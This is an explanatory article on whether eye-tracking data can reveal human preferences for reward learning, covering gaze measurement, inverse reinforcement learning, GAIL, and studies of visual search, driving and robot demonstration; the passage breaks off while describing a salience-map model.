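# Inferring human preferences from gaze: eye-tracking data as a source for reward learning

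## Eye movements, reward learning and the question that joins them

Inferring preferences from gaze means working out what a person wants from where they look. The idea joins two fields. Psychologists have recorded eye movements for more than a century and use them to study reading, attention and choice. In reward learning, computer scientists try to infer a person's goals from their behaviour, so that a machine can act on those goals without anyone having to write them down. Most reward learning relies on deliberate acts, such as demonstrating a task or choosing between two answers. Eye movements are far more frequent, and people make most of them without deciding to. Researchers disagree about how much eye movements reveal about preferences, because several processes move the eyes and only some are related to what a person wants.

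### Why the eyes move

At any moment, a person sees only a small part of the scene sharply. Cones, the retinal cells that serve daylight vision, are concentrated in a small central region called the fovea and become sparser towards the edges. The review *Eye movements when viewing advertisements* reports that the fovea covers the central 2° of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. Vision outside the fovea is blurred, and *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) describes how neighbouring objects there also interfere with each other, so that a person perceives something closer to a texture than to separate objects with definite shapes and positions.

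To see an object in detail, a person has to point the fovea at it. The eyes do this in jumps called saccades, which last about 20 to 50 milliseconds and happen around three times a second. Between saccades, the eyes pause on one spot for 200 to 300 milliseconds on average. These pauses are called fixations, and people take in detail only during them, because the visual system largely suppresses its input during a saccade. Each fixation therefore selects one small part of the scene over the rest. At three saccades a second, a person awake for sixteen hours makes more than 150,000 of these selections a day and can later describe hardly any of them.

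People can pay attention to something without looking at it. A driver watching the road, for example, may still notice a cyclist off to the side. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* (Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2025) quotes the reading researcher Keith Rayner's opinion that gaze and attention mostly coincide, or that attention moves to the next target just before the eyes do. The paper lists this among the assumptions that eye-tracking researchers still debate.

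### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers today use cameras and software. *Webcams as Windows to the Mind?* explains that a laboratory instrument shines near-infrared light at the eye, and its software locates the pupil relative to the light's reflection on the cornea. The line of sight differs from the direction in which the pupil points, by an amount that varies from person to person, so the participant first looks at a few targets in known positions to calibrate the software. The instrument then records a series of samples, each with a time, a position on the screen and often a pupil size. *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 30 to 2,000 samples a second, depending on the model.

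Software then has to group the samples into fixations. A common method, which the makers of the emotion dataset *eSEE-d* used, works by speed:

1. Compute how fast the gaze moved from each sample to the next.
2. Label every sample below a chosen speed as part of a fixation, and every other sample as part of a saccade.
3. Merge each unbroken run of fixation samples into one fixation, located at the centre of the run.
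4. Discard any fixation shorter than a chosen minimum.

*eSEE-d* used a velocity threshold of 45° a second and a minimum fixation duration of 55 milliseconds. *Impact of mask-wearing on emotion recognition accuracy and fixation duration*, a study of how young children read masked faces, used a commercial program's defaults of 30° a second and 60 milliseconds, and merged fixations that were very close together. Different settings can produce different numbers of fixations from the same recording, so Hooge and colleagues ask researchers to publish their settings.

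Researchers draw a boundary around each object of interest to match fixations to objects. Dwell time is the total time the gaze rests inside one boundary. A scanpath is the ordered sequence of fixations, so it also shows the order of looks and how often the gaze moves between objects. Two people may have the same dwell times but different scanpaths. For example, each may spend one second on each of two packets, but one looks at each packet once while the other goes back and forth six times.

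Dwell time can mislead even as a measure of interest. *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling* (Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka, 2026) gives the example of two people looking at the same painting. One spent 8.3 seconds on the central figure and the other 2.2 seconds, but these were similar shares of their total viewing times, 46.3% and 47.5%. Hooge and colleagues add that people also look longer at things that are hard to see or understand, so a long dwell time alone is weak evidence of liking.

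Accuracy is another limit. Researchers state it as an angle, and at a normal viewing distance of 60 centimetres, one degree covers about one centimetre of screen. Nyström and colleagues give an accuracy of about 0.5°, or about half a centimetre, for most commercial screen-based trackers. That is ample to tell which of two products a person looked at, but perhaps not which letter in small type.

Webcams work in visible light, at lower sampling rates, and their results vary a great deal. Kaduk, Goeke and colleagues (2023), in *Webcam eye tracking close to laboratory standards*, recorded people with a webcam and a laboratory tracker at the same time and measured a webcam error of 1.4°, about half a degree worse than the laboratory tracker. They had developed the webcam system themselves and tested it on people without glasses after a five-minute calibration. The makers of WebGazer, a free and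 widely used alternative, reported an average error above 4°. Psarra, Krassanakis and Kesidis (2026), in *Systematic Performance Evaluation of WebGazer Webcam-Based Eye Tracking*, tested its 2016 version on 20 people and measured average errors of 13.6° with few calibration points and 10.3° with many. Even the lower figure is a miss of about a quarter of the screen's width. This spread matters for any plan to collect gaze from very large numbers of people, because webcams are the obvious way to do it.

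### The picture and the task

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of influence on where people look. In bottom-up attention, features of the visual input, such as a bright colour or a hard edge, draw a person's gaze. Salience is how strongly something stands out in this way, whoever is looking, and computer models estimate it from the image alone. In top-down attention, the person's goals, knowledge or values direct their gaze.

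The best-known evidence for top-down attention comes from the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus. He showed people Ilya Repin's painting *They Did Not Expect Him*, in which an exiled revolutionary walks in on his family, and recorded their eye movements for three minutes at a time under different instructions. The scanpaths varied more between instructions than they did among seven people who viewed the painting freely. Yarbus concluded that the eyes settle on whatever carries, or might carry, useful information.

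Fačevicová and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 people, seven instructions and no time limit. When participants had to judge how long the visitor had been away, they spent more than half of their viewing time on him. They almost ignored the furniture when they had to give the people's ages, but not when they had to remember where everything stood. A statistical classifier given only how each person divided their time among seven regions of the painting identified the instruction correctly in 51.7% of cases, compared with about 14% for guessing. However, everyone received the instructions in the same order, so growing familiarity with the painting may explain some of the differences in viewing. *The Changing Landscape*, a review of eye movements in scenes, cites an experiment in which the instruction changed where people fixated but not how long each fixation lasted.

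Researchers call this backward step from gaze to task the inverse Yarbus problem, a name that *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* traces to his work. Inferring a preference from gaze is also a backward step, but it is harder because the experimenter did not assign the preference and so cannot check the answer against a known instruction, as they can with a task.

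### Reward functions and reward models

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, has its own vocabulary for goals. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, explain it with an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge. The *state* is what the screen shows. An *action* is one of the moves the player can make. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step, in this case the points scored. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected total,

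$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Most human activities, unlike games, have no score to use as a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) therefore searches for a reward function that would make a person's observed behaviour sensible. A typical algorithm starts with a random policy, compares its behaviour with the person's, and adjusts the estimated reward so that the person's behaviour scores higher. It then trains a new policy on that estimate and repeats the process until the policy behaves like the person. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, so the result depends on assumptions about how people act.

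Inverse reinforcement learning can be applied to gaze by treating each eye movement as an action. Stony Brook University's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human Attention Modeling* models the viewer as an agent who selects locations in an image to maximize reward. The algorithm then infers a reward function over where the eyes go. This differs from a reward function over what happens in the world, and inferring one from the other requires a further argument.

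Developers of language models usually learn rewards in another way, from comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developers train a reward model, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, describes as a language model converted to output a single score. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores through the logistic function:

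$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$. The developers then use the scores to train another model, rewarding it for answers that score well.

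*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the formula assumes preferences are transitive, can be captured by a single number, and don't depend on who is judging. In practice, these assumptions often fail. The procedure also records only the judge's choice, though a judge who reads two answers for a minute makes about 180 saccades.

### Why researchers want signals that nobody asked for

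People are poor at saying what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets an extremely long layover, which the traveller never thought to rule out. In the paper's experiment, 267 people made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices themselves. A language model that saw a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of the new ones. Given the person's written instructions instead, the same model predicted 71%, which it could match with only two past choices. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing so.

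The gap is three percentage points, and about a quarter of the participants did better with their instructions. The choices were also answers to the experimenters' questions, whereas gaze could be recorded without asking anything, since people produce it while doing something else. Zhang and colleagues include human attention among five kinds of guidance that a learning system could use in place of a hand-written reward function or a full demonstration. Such guidance is appealing partly because some kinds take little effort to give, and partly because it can speed up learning even where a reward or a demonstration already exists.

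### Three things that "preference" can mean

A person's preference could mean what she rates highly, what she chooses, or what she would endorse on reflection, and these can differ. A shopper might rate a chocolate bar as tastier than a bag of nuts, buy the nuts because they cost less, and wish on reflection that she snacked less altogether.

Economists call the second of these revealed preference, and it appeals to machine learning researchers because behaviour can be observed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) questions why such preferences should have authority over what an AI does, since they are at best a very weak proxy for something like happiness or autonomy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that preferences shift with time and context, which makes them a poor target for an AI system with a broad remit. A researcher can check a gaze-based prediction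 against a rating or a purchase, but has no comparable record of what the shopper would endorse on reflection.

### One look at a shelf, four explanations

The same shopper is in front of the shelf again, with the chocolate in a bright red wrapper and the nuts in a plain bag. She looks at the chocolate, then the nuts, then back at the chocolate, where her gaze stays for most of the last second before she picks it up.

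Suppose a shopper choosing a snack looked repeatedly at a chocolate bar in a red wrapper. If gaze reveals a reward function, she looked at the bar because doing so served her goal, and an observer can infer that goal from her fixations. If gaze follows whatever stands out, the red wrapper caught her eye, as it would have for someone who dislikes chocolate. If looking contributes to liking, the time she spent looking at the chocolate helped make her prefer it, so her gaze partly produced the preference that an observer would infer from it. If people look to gather information, she looked back at the chocolate because she was still unsure about something, perhaps the price, and she would have looked less at a snack she already knew she wanted.

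## The view that gaze reveals a reward function

The argument for this view is that people can look closely at only one thing at a time. If they look at whatever helps them achieve their goals, a recording of their eye movements is a record of thousands of small decisions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can then infer the reward behind those decisions, and its mathematics does not require them to be deliberate.

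The order in which people look at objects also fits this view. Someone searching a desk for a computer mouse may look at the keyboard first, because mice usually lie beside keyboards and they can then find the mouse on the next fixation. Unlike a map that gives each object a fixed attractiveness score, a model that selects fixations based on total reward over several steps can represent this behavior.

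### Learning the reward from recordings

Earlier researchers had modelled the eyes as seeking a reward, but they chose the reward themselves, typically the information expected from the next look. Mathe and Sminchisescu (2013), in *Action from Still Image Dataset and Inverse Optimal Control*, learned it from eye-tracking recordings instead. Twelve volunteers looked at 9,157 photographs of people doing things such as reading, phoning or riding a horse. Eight had three seconds per photograph to identify the actions. The other four had two and a half seconds to work out which of eight background elements, such as trees, furniture or water, each photograph contained. Together they made more than a million fixations, and where they looked depended heavily on the task. Only 44.1% of the fixations in the background task landed on regions that people had looked at in the action task.

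Mathe and Sminchisescu used maximum-entropy IRL, a version that allows for inconsistent behaviour. It gives every possible scanpath $\delta$ a probability that depends on its total reward:

$$p(\delta) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right)$$

Here $s_t$ is the position of the eyes at step $t$, $a_t$ is the saccade they make next, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A scanpath with one extra unit of total reward is about 2.7 times as probable. The reward for a saccade is a weighted sum of the visual features at the current fixation, with separate weights for each of 1,000 typical saccades. Training adjusts the weights until the model's scanpaths pass through the same features, on average, as people's.

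They trained one reward function for each task and compared the resulting scanpaths with people's. In the action task, the learned reward reproduced 6.6% of the moves that people made between regions of a photograph, compared with 2.7% for a standard salience model and 2.0% for an information-seeking model. But one person's scanpath matched another's at 34.0%. Even scanpaths from two unrelated photographs matched at 4.9%, because people have general habits of looking. The learned reward was only slightly above that level, so it captured only a little about the particular photograph.

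### How a search becomes states and actions

*Predicting Goal-directed Human Attention Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known work of this kind. It studies visual search, in which a person knows the name of a target, such as a microwave, and has to say whether a photograph contains one. It treats each fixation as a potential source of reward.

IRL needs a state, which in this case is what the viewer knows about the photograph so far. Yang and colleagues approximated it with a segmentation network, which labels the parts of an image. They ran the network on the sharp photograph and on a blurred copy that stood in for peripheral vision. Each run produced 134 maps, one for each of 80 kinds of object and 54 kinds of background, such as wall or pavement. A map holds the network's confidence, at every location, that this kind of thing is there.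 If $L$ stands for the maps from the blurred copy and $H$ for the maps from the sharp photograph, the viewer's beliefs $B$ develop as follows:

$$B_0 = L, \qquad B_{t+1} = M_t \odot H + (1 - M_t) \odot B_t$$

The mask $M_t$ is 1 in a circle around the current fixation and 0 everywhere else, and $\odot$ means multiplying location by location. Suppose the blurred maps give a confidence of 0.3 that a grey shape on the counter is a microwave and 0.1 that a shape on the wall is one. The sharp maps would give 0.9 and 0. When the viewer looks at the counter, the belief there becomes $1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.3 = 0.9$. The belief about the wall stays at $0 \times 0 + 1 \times 0.1 = 0.1$ because the viewer hasn't looked there yet.

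Under this rule, the model retains everything it has fixated. Zelinsky, Chen and colleagues (2020), from the same group at Stony Brook University, used a similar rule in *Predicting Goal-directed Attention Control Using Inverse-Reinforcement Learning* and acknowledge that people forget some of what they fixate. They describe their rule as a tool for fitting a changing state into IRL, not as a theory of memory.

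An action is the choice of the next fixation. Yang and colleagues divided the photograph into a grid of 20 by 32 cells, so the model has 640 options at each step. They also gave the model the search target as input and blocked it from returning to places it had already fixated, since people tend not to go back to a spot they have just searched.

### How the model learns its reward

To learn the reward, Yang and colleagues used an algorithm from *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually shortened to GAIL. It trains two neural networks against each other. One is the policy, which chooses fixations. The other is the discriminator, which receives a state and a fixation and outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a person made that fixation. Training repeats four steps:

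1. The policy generates two scanpaths for each photograph.
2. The discriminator trains on equal numbers of human and generated fixations, so that its output rises for the human ones and falls for the generated ones.
3. Each generated fixation earns a reward equal to the logarithm of the discriminator's output, $r(S, a) = \log D(S, a)$.
4. The policy changes so as to increase its total expected reward.

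A fixation that the discriminator rates as 90% likely to be human gets a reward of $\log 0.9 = -0.11$. At 50% the reward is −0.69, and at 10% it is −2.30. All the rewards are negative, so only the differences between them matter. Raising the rating from 10% to 50% adds about 1.6 to the reward, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds about 0.6. The policy therefore gains most by eliminating fixations that hardly anyone would make.

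The reward in this model is a score for resembling a human searcher. Yang and colleagues interpret it as the searcher's own internal reward, on the grounds that people search well and that a policy that maximises the score searches as people do.

### What 300,000 fixations showed

Training the model required far more recorded searches than anyone had collected. Yang and colleagues built a dataset, COCO-Search18, in which 10 students each searched 6,202 photographs for one of 18 kinds of target, from bottles to stop signs. Half of the photographs contained the target. Each student completed the searches in six sessions of about two hours. The students made about 300,000 fixations, but the model used only 100,232 of them because Yang and colleagues excluded the photographs without a target, the searches that ended in a wrong answer, and every fixation made after the eyes reached the target.

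They then compared the model with several alternatives on photographs held out from training. One was a target detector, trained to recognize the targets without any eye-movement data. Another was a copying network, which had the same state and architecture as the IRL policy but learned only to predict each next fixation.

| Method | Reaching the target within six fixations | Directness of the path | Match with a person's scanpath |
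|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.200 | 0.862 | 0.490 |
| IRL model | 4.509 | 0.826 | 0.422 |
| Target detector | 4.046 | 0.687 | 0.414 |
| Copying network | 3.893 | 0.706 | 0.409 |
| A person's scanpath from another photograph | 0.795 | n/a | 0.295 |

Higher is better in every column. The first measure adds up the probability of having reached the target by each of the first six fixations. The second divides the straight-line distance to the target by the distance the eyes travelled. The third compares the order in which two scanpaths visit regions of the photograph. Its value for people measures how well one searcher's scanpath predicts another's.

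The comparison with the copying network is good evidence that a search is more than a series of separate reactions. Both networks had the same information, but the IRL model, which learned from total reward, took a much more direct path. When Yang and colleagues made the IRL model choose the largest immediate reward instead of the largest total, its directness fell from 0.826 to 0.704, about the level of the copying network. The IRL model also did better with little data. Given 20 training photographs for each target, it scored 4.324 on reaching the target, while the copying network scored 3.906.

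Yang and colleagues also mapped the reward that the model expected from looking at each part of a photograph. For a desk with a laptop and a monitor, the laptop had the higher reward when the target was a mouse, and the monitor did when the target was a TV. In a street scene, when the target was a car, the cars on the road had high reward and a bright stop sign had almost none. The stop sign had high reward when it was the target. The model had also learned where objects usually are. Expected reward was high above a refrigerator or dining table when the target was a microwave, and to the right of the keyboard when the target was a mouse.

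Zelinsky and colleagues trained a model on searches for microwaves and clocks, then tested it on 40 kitchen photographs that contained both. Sixty new people searched these photographs, half for the microwave and half for the clock. Both groups saw the same photographs so that salience couldn't explain any difference in where they looked. People looking for a microwave tended to scan the counters, and people looking for a clock looked higher up the walls. The model did the same, and it predicted their scanpaths about as well as other searchers' scanpaths did. It was slightly worse than people at reaching the target within six saccades.

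### Attentive drivers

*MEDIRL* (Baee, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2019) extended the same idea from the artificial task of searching for a named object to driving, where the target changes from moment to moment. Twenty experienced drivers sat at a steering wheel and pedals and watched 21 dashcam videos, each about 30 seconds long and ending in a rear-end collision. They had to imagine that they were driving and look for signs of danger. The model's state included a sharp patch around the current fixation, a blurred version of the rest of the frame, the lanes, the distance to other objects, and the vehicle ahead and its brake lights. The reward was learned through maximum-entropy IRL, with a neural network in place of the weighted sum.

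On an existing set of driving videos, the model's predicted attention maps correlated with the real ones at 0.82 to 0.94, depending on the manoeuvre. The best of five other models reached 0.76 to 0.89. On the new collision videos, the model's lead in correlation shrank to 0.03 or less, but it still did better on another measure of how much the maps differed.

Baee and colleagues wanted to model attentive driving, so they left out any sequence of fixations with more than 40% of its looks on things such as trees and advertisements. Yang and colleagues had chosen photographs without people or animals, which attract the eyes whatever the task. Both choices make sense for predicting task-driven gaze, but they excluded many looks that might not have served a goal, so neither study tests how much of everyday looking does.

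### Gaze as a clue to what a demonstration means

The models described so far learn a reward for looking, and whether that reward indicates anything about the outcomes a person wants is a separate question. Gaze can also help an algorithm learn a reward for outcomes directly. Robots often learn from demonstrations, whose purpose can be ambiguous. Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, tested whether the demonstrator's gaze could be used to identify the intended purpose.

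In their example, a yellow bowl and a red plate sit side by side on a table with a gap between them, and a person puts a ladle in the gap. The person might have been following the instruction "to the right of the bowl" or "to the left of the plate", and the action looks the same in both cases. The difference matters later, when the robot has to place a ladle on a table where the bowl and plate are far apart.

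Saran and colleagues used Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward function $R$ and updates it in the light of the demonstrations $D$. Normally the starting probabilities ignore gaze. They made them depend on the gaze record $G$:

$$P(R \mid D, G) \propto P(D \mid R)\, P(R \mid G)$$

The term $P(D \mid R)$ is high when the demonstrated action is good under $R$. In the ladle example, it is equally high for "near the bowl" and "near the plate", so it doesn't distinguish between them. The gaze term compares each pair of objects and penalizes a candidate reward that gives less weight to the object the person looked at longer. The penalty equals the ratio of the two looking times.

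Suppose the demonstrator looked at the bowl for three seconds and at the plate for one. A candidate reward that depends only on the plate reverses this order, so its penalty is $3/1 = 3$. A candidate that depends only on the bowl has no penalty, and neither does one that weighs both objects equally, so the algorithm favors both over the first. Gaze therefore rules out the reversed order but does not determine exactly how much each object matters.

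The method relies on people looking longer at the object that defines the goal, and on average they did. The difference was statistically significant when people performed the task themselves in front of the robot's camera. When they moved the robot's arm by hand, it was significant only for those new to robots. Saran and colleagues then ran the algorithm with and without gaze, and tested the resulting policies on 100 simulated arrangements of the bowl and plate. The policy loss measures how much worse a policy does than the best possible one, judged by the true instruction:

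| Demonstrations | True instruction | Loss without gaze | Loss with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five on video | Bowl | 0.678 | 0.046 |
| Five on video | Plate | 0.036 | 0.021 |
| Five with the robot's arm | Bowl | 0.619 | 0.329 |
| Five with the robot's arm | Plate | 0.081 | 0.032 |
| One on video | Bowl | 0.486 | 0.098 |
| One on video | Plate | 0.184 | 0.120 |
| One with the robot's arm | Bowl | 0.073 | 0.043 |
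| One with the robot's arm | Plate | 0.666 | 0.225 |

Without gaze, the algorithm could do well on one instruction only by doing badly on the other, because the demonstrations were practically identical. Adding gaze reduced the loss in all eight cases. With five video demonstrations, the average reduction was 67.4%. The loss fell by about 93% for the bowl, where the algorithm had done very badly without gaze, and by 42% for the plate, where it had already done well. The test favoured gaze because it used a single simple task that the researchers had designed to have two possible meanings. Still, it shows how gaze can add information about a goal that the action alone leaves open.

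### The equipment changes where people look

People who moved the robot's arm by hand kept glancing at its gripper. They shifted their gaze between objects 12 times as many times as in the video demonstrations, partly because guiding the arm took much longer. When the algorithm had five demonstrations to learn from, gaze was also less useful in this condition.

In *Where Do Humans Look When Demonstrating to Robots?*, Ishida, Matsubara and colleagues (2026) studied this effect systematically. Eight people picked up cutlery and put it in a cup or on a knife rest, using their own hands and three robotic devices. In the most restrictive set-up, the person moved one robot arm while a second arm, some distance away, copied it with a slight delay. The person couldn't feel what the second arm was touching. People looked at the gripper considerably more in this set-up, presumably because they had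 to check by eye what they would normally have felt with their own hands. Another eight people did the task through a headset, and a view from above also shifted their gaze towards the hand. Telling participants to look at the objects reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The researchers then trained robot policies on one set of demonstrations from the two-arm device and varied only the source of the gaze data. The policies received images that stayed clear around the predicted gaze point and faded into a pattern further away. Without gaze, the robot picked up a fork in 43.8% of trials, or 18.8% when unfamiliar objects were on the table. With gaze data from people using their own hands, these figures rose to 75.0% and 68.8%. With gaze data from the two-arm device, the robot failed every time. Each figure comes from only 16 trials, but a drop from 44% to zero is unlikely to be due to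 chance. Ishida and colleagues suggest that looks at the gripper add nothing because the robot already has its gripper's position, and that gaze divided between several things is harder to predict.

The participants had the same goal with every device, but an algorithm that treated looking time as a measure of importance would have inferred that some of them cared more about the gripper. An observer has to know what else a person needed their eyes for before treating a fixation as evidence about their goal.

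### Robots that follow a person's eyes

Some recent robots use gaze without inferring any reward from it. *Gaze2Act* (Zuo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for a humanoid robot that acts on spoken or written instructions and camera images. The user wears eye-tracking glasses and says a keyword while looking at an object. The software finds the same object in the robot's camera view, outlines it, and passes the outline and gaze point to the policy that controls the robot's movements. The instruction can then be as vague as "pick up the outlined object".

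Zuo and colleagues tested the gaze system on 15 tasks with 50 trials each, including choosing between similar cups, picking up transparent bottles and grasping a hammer by a particular part. With gaze, the robot succeeded in 83.5% of trials. The same underlying model succeeded in 23.2% with language alone, even when given the most specific description available, and the better of two systems that turned descriptions into outlines succeeded in 41.5%. Gaze helped most when the target was hard to describe. In a task with several similar pieces of bread, the robot chose the right one in 98% of trials with gaze and 28% with language alone. For cups that were easier to describe, one of the description-based systems did slightly better than the gaze system, choosing correctly in 96% of trials compared with 92%.

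The robot performed less well when the user switched to another object partway through a movement. It succeeded in 14 of 30 trials, compared with 4 and 5 for the two systems that relied on descriptions.

In this system, looking is close to pointing, because the robot uses the user's gaze only at the moment marked by the keyword. This avoids much of the difficulty of interpreting gaze, but gives up its main attraction for reward learning, which is that people produce it without being asked. The system still assumes that the user is looking at the intended target at that moment. Zuo and colleagues list this as a limitation, since a user's gaze may drift or explore.

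### The searchers knew what they were looking for

A sceptic can object that the experiments supporting this view mostly recovered what the experimenters had specified. Yang and colleagues told each student to find a microwave and gave the model the same target, so a reward map with high values at the microwave partly reflects that instruction. In Saran and colleagues' experiment, people looked at the bowl after reading an instruction that mentioned it.

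Results from two studies support much of this objection. Yang and colleagues' target detector was trained without eye-movement data, yet it scored 0.414 for matching people's scanpaths, almost as good as the IRL model's 0.422. A scanpath from the wrong photograph scores 0.295 and another person's scanpath scores 0.490. Knowing where the target is covers about 61% of the gap between those two scores, and the learned reward raises this to 65%. When Yang and colleagues removed the map of the target from the IRL model's state, the model's score for reaching the target fell from 4.42 to 2.27. In the driving study, adding an input for whether the driver was braking, merging or keeping to a lane raised the model's correlation on the collision videos from 0.33 to 0.70.

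The learned reward was also much the same for everyone. Yang and colleagues trained a model on nine students' searches, and it predicted the tenth student's searches about as well as a model trained on that student's own. This is useful for predicting search, but a reward that ten people share because they all received the same instruction isn't evidence about what any one of them prefers.

However, the instruction doesn't explain everything. Removing the maps of all the other objects, while keeping the target's, reduced the score even further, to 2.05. The students knew without being told that microwaves stand on counters and mice lie beside keyboards, and the model recovered some of that knowledge from their eye movements. *Target-absent Human Attention* (2022) extended the approach to photographs that don't contain the target, and to the moment when people give up. Searchers still look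 in certain places first in these photographs, which the target's position can't explain.

But knowing where microwaves are is different from wanting one. To show that gaze reveals a goal, researchers would have to hide the goal from the algorithm and test whether it could infer it. When the possible goals are known, they could use the learned rewards to do this, by computing how probable a new scanpath is under each of the 18 rewards and choosing the target whose reward makes it most probable. The shopper in front of a shelf is a harder case, because no one has a list of the things she might want.

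### What remains when imitation succeeds

GAIL has its own difficulty as a way to find rewards, because the reward it gives a look depends on the policy as well as on human behavior. Suppose that people who have seen one part of a kitchen look at the oven next 30% of the time, while the policy does so only 10% of the time. The best possible discriminator, trained on equal numbers of human and generated fixations, would rate this look at $0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75$, which gives a reward of −0.29. After further training, the policy also looks at the oven 30% of the time. The best rating is then 0.5 and the reward falls to −0.69, although the people's behavior has not changed.

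Once the policy imitates people perfectly, every look gets the same reward. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that a fully trained discriminator then returns 0.5 for both the imitator and the original. The reward is −0.69 everywhere, so it can't be used to infer preferences. For this reason, the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning. According to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018), GAIL's rewards can be good enough to reproduce behaviour without corresponding to a true reward. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) adds that even the expert's own behaviour may not be optimal under them.

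Yang and colleagues' reward maps are not flat. Their policy hadn't matched human gaze exactly, so the discriminator still had differences to detect. If the maps reflect the discriminator's output at that point, they may partly show where the policy still didn't match people, as well as where people find it rewarding to look.

The problem lies in this algorithm and not in the idea of learning rewards from gaze. Mathe and Sminchisescu's method and the driving model both contain an explicit reward function, which doesn't vanish when the imitation is good. Adversarial training can be repaired too. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) shows that if the discriminator also receives the policy's own probability $\pi$ for each behaviour, the method becomes equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL. The discriminator then has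 the form

$$D = \frac{e^{f}}{e^{f} + \pi}$$

where $f$ is the learned reward. An output of 0.5 now means that $e^f = \pi$, so $f$ equals the logarithm of $\pi$. If people, and therefore the policy, choose one look 40% of the time and another 10% of the time, the rewards differ by $\log 4$, or about 1.39, even after training has finished. The reward is correct up to a constant.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed this into a practical algorithm whose rewards could train new policies after the environment had changed. Yang and colleagues cite this algorithm but chose GAIL because it imitates well in complex settings. GAIL was a reasonable choice for predicting scanpaths, but it is a weaker basis for their further claim to have recovered the reward that people use.

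### Predicting gaze without a reward

Predicting scanpaths no longer requires a reward function. *OAT* (2024) describes how the Stony Brook researchers themselves switched to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. *UniAR* (2023) takes an image as input and outputs the fixation coordinates as text, one character at a time. *DeepGaze3.5-VL* (2026) also predicts scanpaths as a series of tokens. *Beyond Average* (2024) reports that deep networks, reinforcement learning and transformers had together raised scanpath prediction to human-level accuracy.

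This weakens one argument for the view. In 2020, the IRL model predicted gaze better than its rivals, which suggested that it reflected how people actually search. If models without a reward can predict gaze just as well, accurate prediction alone is no evidence that people are maximising one. A reward function would still be useful because, unlike copied behaviour, it should carry over to new conditions. A robot whose camera sees the whole room sharply doesn't need to imitate the jumps of a human eye, but it could still use a reward that specifies the goal of the search.

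Other researchers now work in the opposite direction, choosing a reward, training a model to maximise it, and checking whether the model's gaze looks human. In *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026), a vision-language model with a simulated fovea is rewarded for fixations that help it describe what is happening in a scene, and it develops human-like fixations. This is some of the best support for the claim that eye movements serve a purpose, because the human-like gaze results from training on a reward chosen in advance.

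The rewards in such work differ widely, however. *RL-ScanIQA* (2026), which judges the quality of 360° images, rewards a scanpath for covering new areas, for variety and for leading to an accurate quality score. It also favours areas near the horizon, because people tend to look there. *Learning Human Visual Attention on 3D Surfaces through Geometry-Queried Semantic Priors* (2026) rewards moving to salient regions and avoiding recent fixations. A viewer whose eyes went to whatever stood out would therefore also maximise a reward in the formal sense, so fitting a reward function to someone's gaze doesn't show that the reward is something they want.

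## The view that gaze follows whatever stands out

Sceptics believe that a recording of someone's gaze contains more information about the picture than about the viewer. They think the stimulus and the mechanics of the eye determine so much of where people look that it is a mistake to infer values from a fixation. One of their arguments is that models can predict many fixations without any information about who is looking.

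### How to compute a salience map

The classic model of this kind comes from Itti, Koch and Niebur (1998), in *A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis*. It takes a colour photograph and produces a salience map, which gives each location a single number for how much it stands out. The model has no goals and cannot recognise objects. It works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the photograph, from full size down to 1/256 of the width and height.
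2. Split each copy into three feature channels. One is for intensity, the average of the red, green and blue values. One is for colour contrasts, red against green and blue against yellow. The last is for edges at four orientations.
3. Subtract a coarse copy from a finer one at every location and keep the size of the difference. The fine copy gives the value at a point (the centre) and the coarse copy gives the value of the area around it (the surround), so a large difference means that the point is unlike its surroundings. Six pairs of scales yield 42 maps: 6 for intensity, 12 for colour and 24 for orientation.
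4. Normalise each map. Rescale it to run from 0 to a fixed maximum $M$, find the average $\bar{m}$ of all its peaks except the highest, and multiply the whole map by $(M - \bar{m})^2$.
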